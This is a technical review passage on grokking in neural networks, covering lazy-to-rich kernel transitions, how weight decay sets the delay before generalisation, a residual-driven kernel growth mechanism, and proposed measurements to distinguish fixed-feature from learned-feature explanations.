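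Kumar and colleagues controlled whether grokking occurred by changing the output multiplier α. They subtracted the initial output and divided the learning rate by α², so that early fitting took equally long at every α. A large α lengthened the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, and a small one removed it. α had the same effect in networks trained on MNIST and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with AdamW. The transformer's delay vanished at α = 0.15. Raising its weight decay from 1 to 5 at α = 0.5 also removed the delay, and raising α to 1.4 brought it back.

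In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept the architecture and inputs fixed and changed only the labels. They ranked the eigenvectors of the initial kernel on random inputs by decreasing eigenvalue and trained the network to reproduce a different one in each run. The network generalised immediately on the first eigenvector, grokked on the 70th and never generalised on the 100th. The outcome therefore depended on how well the initial kernel matched the labels.

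*Position* (2025) concludes from such results that one can start a network in the feature-learning regime, by using smaller initial weights or larger targets, instead of waiting for it to leave the kernel regime.

The evidence is weaker for the transformer than for the small regression problem. The transformer's loss diverged early from that of its linearised version, but it still grokked. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalisation, but not necessary.

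Their experiments also count against the older explanation that grokking happens because the weights shrink. When they trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, it grokked while its weights grew. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of the weights' size as unclear.

### How weight decay ends the kernel regime

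Lyu and colleagues proved that a network can stay in the kernel regime for a long time and then leave it abruptly. Their theorem covers smooth homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c raised to a fixed power. The weights start at α times a fixed vector θ̄, where α is large, and the network's initial output is zero. Training follows gradient flow with weight decay of strength ω.

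During the kernel regime the weights are approximately αe^(−ωt)θ̄. They shrink steadily, but their direction barely changes, because large weights can fit the data with a tiny turn. This stops working when the factor αe^(−ωt) has fallen to about 1, which happens at

t ≈ ln α / ω

For α = 100 and ω = 0.0001, that is about 46,000 units of time. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for any small fraction c and large enough α, the network still computes the kernel solution at (1 − c) times this value. By (1 + c) times this value, it has come close to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for fitting the data with the smallest possible weights. The transition's share of the delay therefore shrinks toward zero as α grows.

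The kernel's size can change greatly here while its shape barely changes. In a two-layer network, the tangent features shrink in proportion to the weights, so reducing the weights' scale from 100 to 1 shrinks the kernel 10,000-fold. The kernel distance stays close to zero because the weights keep their direction. The trace can therefore change a lot even if the network has learned no features.

A network with paired weights makes the later change of shape visible. For

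f(x) = Σ (uₖ² − vₖ²) xₖ

the kernel is

K(x, x') = 4 Σ (uₖ² + vₖ²) xₖx'ₖ

If all the weights start equal, the kernel gives every input the same importance, and the first solution uses all of them. Weight decay later favours solutions that use few inputs, and the kernel shrinks along the rest. Lyu and colleagues trained this network on 256 examples with 100,000 inputs each, only three of which determined the label, and it grokked.

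They also constructed the opposite case, which they call "misgrokking". When the labels depended on a direction spread over all the inputs, the kernel solution reached 100% test accuracy, and further training reduced it to nearly 50%. Leaving the kernel regime therefore improves test accuracy only when the learned features suit the task better than the initial ones.

In experiments on modular addition, larger initial weights delayed the jump in accuracy, and stronger weight decay made it happen sooner, unless the decay was strong enough to prevent fitting. Without weight decay, the network still generalised eventually, but less abruptly. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a similar order of events, in which the network converges quickly to the lazy solution and then moves slowly towards the rich one.

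### The adaptive kernel is a different object

Some theories of grokking use a kernel other than the eNTK. Pracher and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel that uses an adaptive kernel to relate grokking in two-layer networks to a first-order phase transition, in which a property of the system changes abruptly.

An adaptive kernel of this type is the product of the hidden activations at two inputs, averaged over the weights that noisy training settles into. The eNTK is computed from a single network at one point in training, and it also includes the first layer's gradients. In the two-neuron network, the output layer contributes 1 to K(1, 1) = 1.25 and the first layer contributes 0.25. Only the output layer's contribution has a counterpart in the adaptive kernel. A jump in the adaptive kernel is a difference between networks that have settled under different conditions,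 so it does not imply that the eNTK jumps during a run.

### What direct measurements found

Pracher and colleagues also describe two 2024 studies that measured the eNTK while networks grokked. In one, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues used sparse parity, where each input is a list of +1s and −1s and the label is the product of the values at a few fixed positions. The kernel's leading eigenvectors were at first unrelated to the labels and became predictive of them as the network began to generalise.

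Sparse parity is hard for an untrained kernel that depends only on dot products between inputs. There are 9,880 ways to choose three of the 40 positions, and such a kernel gives the products of all 9,880 triples the same eigenvalue. Because it doesn't distinguish the three positions that determine the label from any others, a leading eigenvector that predicts the label is good evidence that training has changed the features.

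Zheng and colleagues studied delayed generalisation in image classification and found that the eNTK had already changed substantially by the time test accuracy improved. The improvement coincided more closely with changes in the geometry of the network's internal representations. A large kernel distance therefore shows that a network has left the kernel regime, but not that it is about to generalise. Lin's overlap curves for modular addition are more specific because they compare the kernel with waves that the solution is known to use.

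### A residual remains after fitting

These measurements don't explain why the kernel keeps changing after training accuracy reaches 100%. The equation of motion implies that the kernel changes only if some residuals are nonzero or weight decay is applied. For networks trained with squared loss, Pracher and colleagues derive a mechanism that requires both.

Take a bias-free network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Doubling all its weights quadruples its output, and it follows that Jθ = 2f, where θ lists the parameters and f the training outputs. Weight decay of strength ω then adds −2ωf to the outputs' rate of change. Since f = σ + y, where y holds the targets, the residuals obey

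dσ/dt = −(K + 2ω)σ − 2ωy

If the kernel stays fixed, the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ settles at

σ = −2ωy/(λ + 2ω)

where σ and y now stand for components along that eigenvector. Weight decay keeps pulling the output towards zero, and the data pull it back with a strength of λ. For ω = 0.01, the final residual is 2% of the target along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, but 67% along one with eigenvalue 0.01. The network can classify every training example correctly in this state, because accuracy depends only on which output is largest.

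The remaining fraction is largest for patterns with the smallest eigenvalues. In the run on addition modulo 97 described below, ω was 2.88 in the units of this formula, so only patterns with an eigenvalue above about 52 could have a residual below 10%.

### The residual strengthens the kernel

The next step follows one direction u in the space of outputs, such as a wave that the task requires. Let λ = u · Ku be the kernel's strength along u. Adding weight decay to the kernel's equation of motion and keeping only this direction gives

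dλ/dt = −aσ − 2ωλ

The number a measures how strongly a residual along u changes λ. With a positive a and target, the remaining residual is negative, so −aσ raises the kernel's strength while weight decay lowers it. A stronger kernel then reduces the residual, and the two settle at

λ* = −ω + √(ω² + ay)

A direction with no part in the target has y = 0 and no residual to support it, so its strength decays to zero.

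The equation is exact for a two-layer linear network with a single input, where a = 4f/n. With n = 100, a target of 1 and ω = 0.01, a network that starts from f = 0 and λ = 2 quickly fits 99% of the target. Over the next few hundred units of time, λ falls to 0.18 and the residual grows from 1% to 10% of the target. The final value of λ matches the formula for λ* if we use the final output, 0.9, to calculate a.

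The kernel in this example shrinks even though a is positive, because its initial strength is far above λ*. Positive coupling makes the kernel grow only along directions that start below λ*. The value of a also changes during training, starting at zero and rising as the output grows.

Because the residual adjusts quickly, Pracher and colleagues replace it with its settled value at the current λ:

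dλ/dt = 2ω [ay/(λ + 2ω) − λ]

The whole right-hand side is multiplied by ω, so the kernel's strength changes over a time of about 1/ω. In training steps, this is 1/(learning rate × weight decay), however the loss is normalised. Lyu and colleagues' network has a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.0001, which gives 5 million steps, the right order of magnitude for a jump between one and ten million steps.

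Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, reached a related conclusion through a different analysis, in which the output layer first fits the labels using random hidden features. The gradient that then reaches the hidden layer carries information about the labels, and is proportional to the weight decay when the weight decay is small. In experiments on addition modulo 71, averaged over 15 seeds, networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

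Tian also finds a gradient with the same structure at the very beginning of training, before the output layer has fitted anything, provided that layer's initial weights are small. This gradient does not depend on weight decay, so a network can begin to learn features without a leftover residual. This may help explain why Kumar and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay.

### From smooth growth to a jump in accuracy

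In this theory, accuracy can change abruptly even though the kernel's strength changes smoothly, because a held-out example counts as correct only once the right answer has the highest score. Suppose λ rises from 0 to 1 at a constant rate over 10,000 steps, and every held-out example becomes correct at some value of λ between 0.70 and 0.75. Accuracy then rises from 0 to 100% within 500 steps.

Pracher and colleagues replace these individual values with a single threshold that λ must reach for the network to generalise. This threshold divides combinations of learning rate and weight decay into regions. If the product of learning rate and weight decay is too small, λ doesn't reach the threshold before training ends, and the network only memorises. If weight decay is too strong, λ* lies below the threshold, and the network never generalises, however long it trains. Even stronger decay prevents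 the network from fitting its training data, and a very large learning rate makes training unstable.

### The kernel of one run, and a map of thousands

Pracher and colleagues measured the kernel during one run on addition modulo 97. The network had 256 hidden neurons and trained on 2,376 of the 4,753 unordered pairs. For each pair of training examples, they computed the kernel entry between the outputs for their correct answers. They averaged these entries for each pair of answers, which gave a 97×97 matrix, and rescaled it to have 1s on its diagonal.

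Periodic stripes in this matrix grew clearer between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was level for much of that time. The four leading eigenvectors sharpened into waves over the 97 answers. With a learning rate of 40 and a weight decay of 0.000025, the predicted timescale was 1,000 steps, and the run lasted 20 times as long.

The stripes are better evidence than the waves, because any symmetric matrix whose entries depend only on the difference between two answers, modulo 97, has waves as eigenvectors, even if the network has learned nothing about addition. Stripes mean that some frequencies have much larger eigenvalues than others. Because of the rescaling, however, the measurement shows only a change of shape, not that λ grew in absolute terms, which the theory requires.

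Pracher and colleagues tested the predicted regions by training 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decay strengths, for 24,000 steps each. The regions appeared as predicted. Among the networks that grokked, the step at which held-out accuracy first reached 10% was roughly proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay).

Two runs illustrate the role of this product. One had a timescale of about 3,600 steps and reached 90% held-out accuracy at step 8,300. The other had a timescale of about 35,000 steps, longer than the whole run, and was still only memorising at the end.

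A grid of 1,890 one-block transformers, covering 42 learning rates and 45 weight decay strengths, gave a similar map after 60,000 steps. The derivation does not cover these transformers because their normalisation layers and attention break the rule that Jθ = 2f. The transformers that grokked took a median of 0.92 times the predicted timescale to reach 80% held-out accuracy.

### What is assumed and what is fitted

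The reduced equations assume that a is positive and changes slowly, and that the direction u hardly interacts with other directions. Pracher and colleagues state that the positive sign doesn't follow from the network's structure or the symmetry of the task. They give a formula for calculating a from the measured kernel and residuals, but don't report any values of a. Isolating one direction is also a strong simplification, because modular addition combines waves of several frequencies.

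Pracher and colleagues did not measure the kernel in either grid. Their curve for the boundary between memorising and grokking has four numbers that they fitted to that boundary. With these values, λ rises by only 0.03% between the end of fitting the training data and generalisation, at 1/25 of the theoretical speed. They treat the numbers as effective values that do not determine how much the kernel grows. The grid therefore supports the predicted dependence on learning rate and weight decay, but not the claim that the kernel grows a lot.

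Even the slope is only approximate. Where weight decay was weak, the learning rate needed for grokking scaled as weight decay to the power −1.17, compared with −0.90 for the fitted curve and −1 for exact inverse proportionality.

### Changing the kernel early

Pracher and colleagues also intervened on the kernel. They trained a deeper network on addition modulo 97 and computed its 97×97 kernel between answers. They then trained 40 pairs of shallower networks. The two networks in each pair had the same initial weights and data. For the first 3,000 steps, they added a penalty to one network's loss for the difference between its kernel and the deeper network's. After that, both networks trained on the same loss.

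The networks with the early penalty reached 50% held-out accuracy after 13,528 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. The average speed-up within pairs was a factor of 1.5. This is good evidence that the kernel's shape early in training affects when a network generalises.

The result is less specific to the residual mechanism, because a better kernel at step 3,000 could bring generalisation forward even if the kernel never changed again. Matching the whole matrix also changes many directions at once, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge. As a control, a penalty towards the same matrix with its 97 answers in random order would show whether the gain requires the right structure or just an early disturbance of the weights.

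### Grokking with a fixed kernel

Delayed generalisation doesn't require a change in the kernel. For example, the linear model f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ has a constant kernel, x · x'. The model starts with θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 10 and is trained on the single input (1, 0) with target 1. The test is whether the sign of its output matches the sign of x₁ on the four inputs (±1, ±1).

The training example determines θ₁, which comes within 1% of its final value in about 5 units of time. The example does not affect θ₂, which shrinks only through weight decay, following 10e^(−ωt). While θ₂ is larger than θ₁, the model is wrong on two of the four test inputs. With ω = 0.001, θ₂ falls below θ₁ after about 2,300 units of time, and test accuracy jumps from 50% to 100% in a single step.

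The delay is ln 10/ω, which has the same form as Lyu and colleagues' formula. In training steps, it is proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay). So neither a sharp jump nor this timescale is evidence of feature learning.

Researchers have established the same point for more general models. Pracher and colleagues cite Levi and colleagues (2024), who analysed grokking in linear estimators. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression trained by gradient descent with weight decay, and derived how the delay depends on the training settings. For linear models, Kim (2026) derived the timescale 1/(learning rate × weight decay) exactly.

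In *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, Amir (2026) constructs a family of models with fixed features in which the delay grows without limit while the rise in accuracy from 0 to 1 takes less and less time. The delay comes from small eigenvalues, and the rise is sudden because the test predictions all become correct at nearly the same moment. Amir also proves that one cannot, in general, tell from the training dynamics alone whether and when a model will generalise. The linear model also illustrates this, because the kernel matrix of its training data is the single number 1, which contains no information about θ₂.

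A fixed kernel is a less convincing explanation for modular addition. According to Pracher and colleagues, a 2024 analysis by Mohamadi and colleagues found that networks in the early kernel regime can need far more examples for this task than networks that have learned features. One-hot inputs don't encode the order of the numbers, so an untrained network's kernel treats 5 and 6 as no more closely related than 5 and 60.

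### Kernel machines that grok

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar and colleagues showed that Recursive Feature Machines also grok on modular arithmetic. These machines have no hidden layer and learn their features from the AGOP instead of by gradient descent. Pracher and colleagues describe the features for the task as emerging after the training loss has vanished. According to *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), Mallinar and colleagues also proved that such features can implement the Fourier solution.

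The kernel changes before the machine generalises, which supports the lazy-to-rich account's claim that generalisation depends on better features. But no training error is left to drive the change, which weakens the account's explanation of how those features arise. The residual of Pracher and colleagues can therefore be at most one of several ways to produce them.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

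Several common measurements do not distinguish between competing explanations of grokking. A timescale of 1/(learning rate × weight decay) is consistent with both fixed and learned features. The kernel's trace can change by orders of magnitude while the kernel keeps its shape, and the kernel distance can grow well before the network generalises.

A fall in the kernel's effective rank is not enough to predict grokking either. Truong and colleagues track the normalised entropy (the entropy divided by its maximum) of the eigenvalues of the last hidden layer's activation covariance. Apart from zeros and a constant factor, these are also the eigenvalues of the output layer's centred eNTK for one output. For a layer of 128 neurons, their threshold of 0.609 corresponds to an effective rank of about 19. The normalised entropy fell below this threshold in all ten of their transformer runs, on average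 1,020 steps before generalisation. But in fully connected networks, it also fell without grokking.

The following measurements would give different results:

| Measurement | If the features stay fixed | If generalisation needs new features |
|---|---|---|
| Linearise the network once it has fitted its data, then continue with the same weight decay | The linearised model groks at about the same time | The linearised model stays inaccurate or improves much later |
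| Fit the labels from scratch with the kernel from each checkpoint | Held-out accuracy is the same at every checkpoint | Held-out accuracy rises after the training data are fitted |
| Record u · Ku along task directions, without rescaling | It stays constant | It changes relative to other directions |

A test that uses kernel regression to fit the labels from scratch would correctly classify the linear model as having fixed features. Kernel regression on the model's one training example predicts x₁, which has the right sign on all four test inputs from the start. The delay in generalization comes entirely from the initial weight θ₂, which kernel regression leaves out. The test works only if it includes the kernel entries between held-out and training inputs.

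If the features do change, the kernel's final shape is not enough to distinguish the possible causes. Under the residual mechanism, dλ/dt + 2ωλ should equal −aσ along each task direction, with a > 0. Testing this requires measuring the unscaled kernel and the residuals at closely spaced checkpoints, and calculating a from the network's derivatives rather than fitting it to the kernel's growth. Grokking without weight decay would need a different source of kernel movement, such as the small errors that remain while the loss is still falling.

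Theories that rank solutions don't explain when grokking happens. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) compares memorising and generalising solutions by their local learning coefficient, which is smaller when more parameter settings near a solution have almost the same loss. In the paper's generic formula for networks with squared activations, the coefficient is half the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the function. The eNTK over all inputs has one nonzero eigenvalue for each of these ways. The coefficient depends on the number of nonzero eigenvalues but not on their size, which determines how fast a network learns. So the paper uses the coefficient to explain which solution is preferable, and attributes the timing of the transition to training dynamics.
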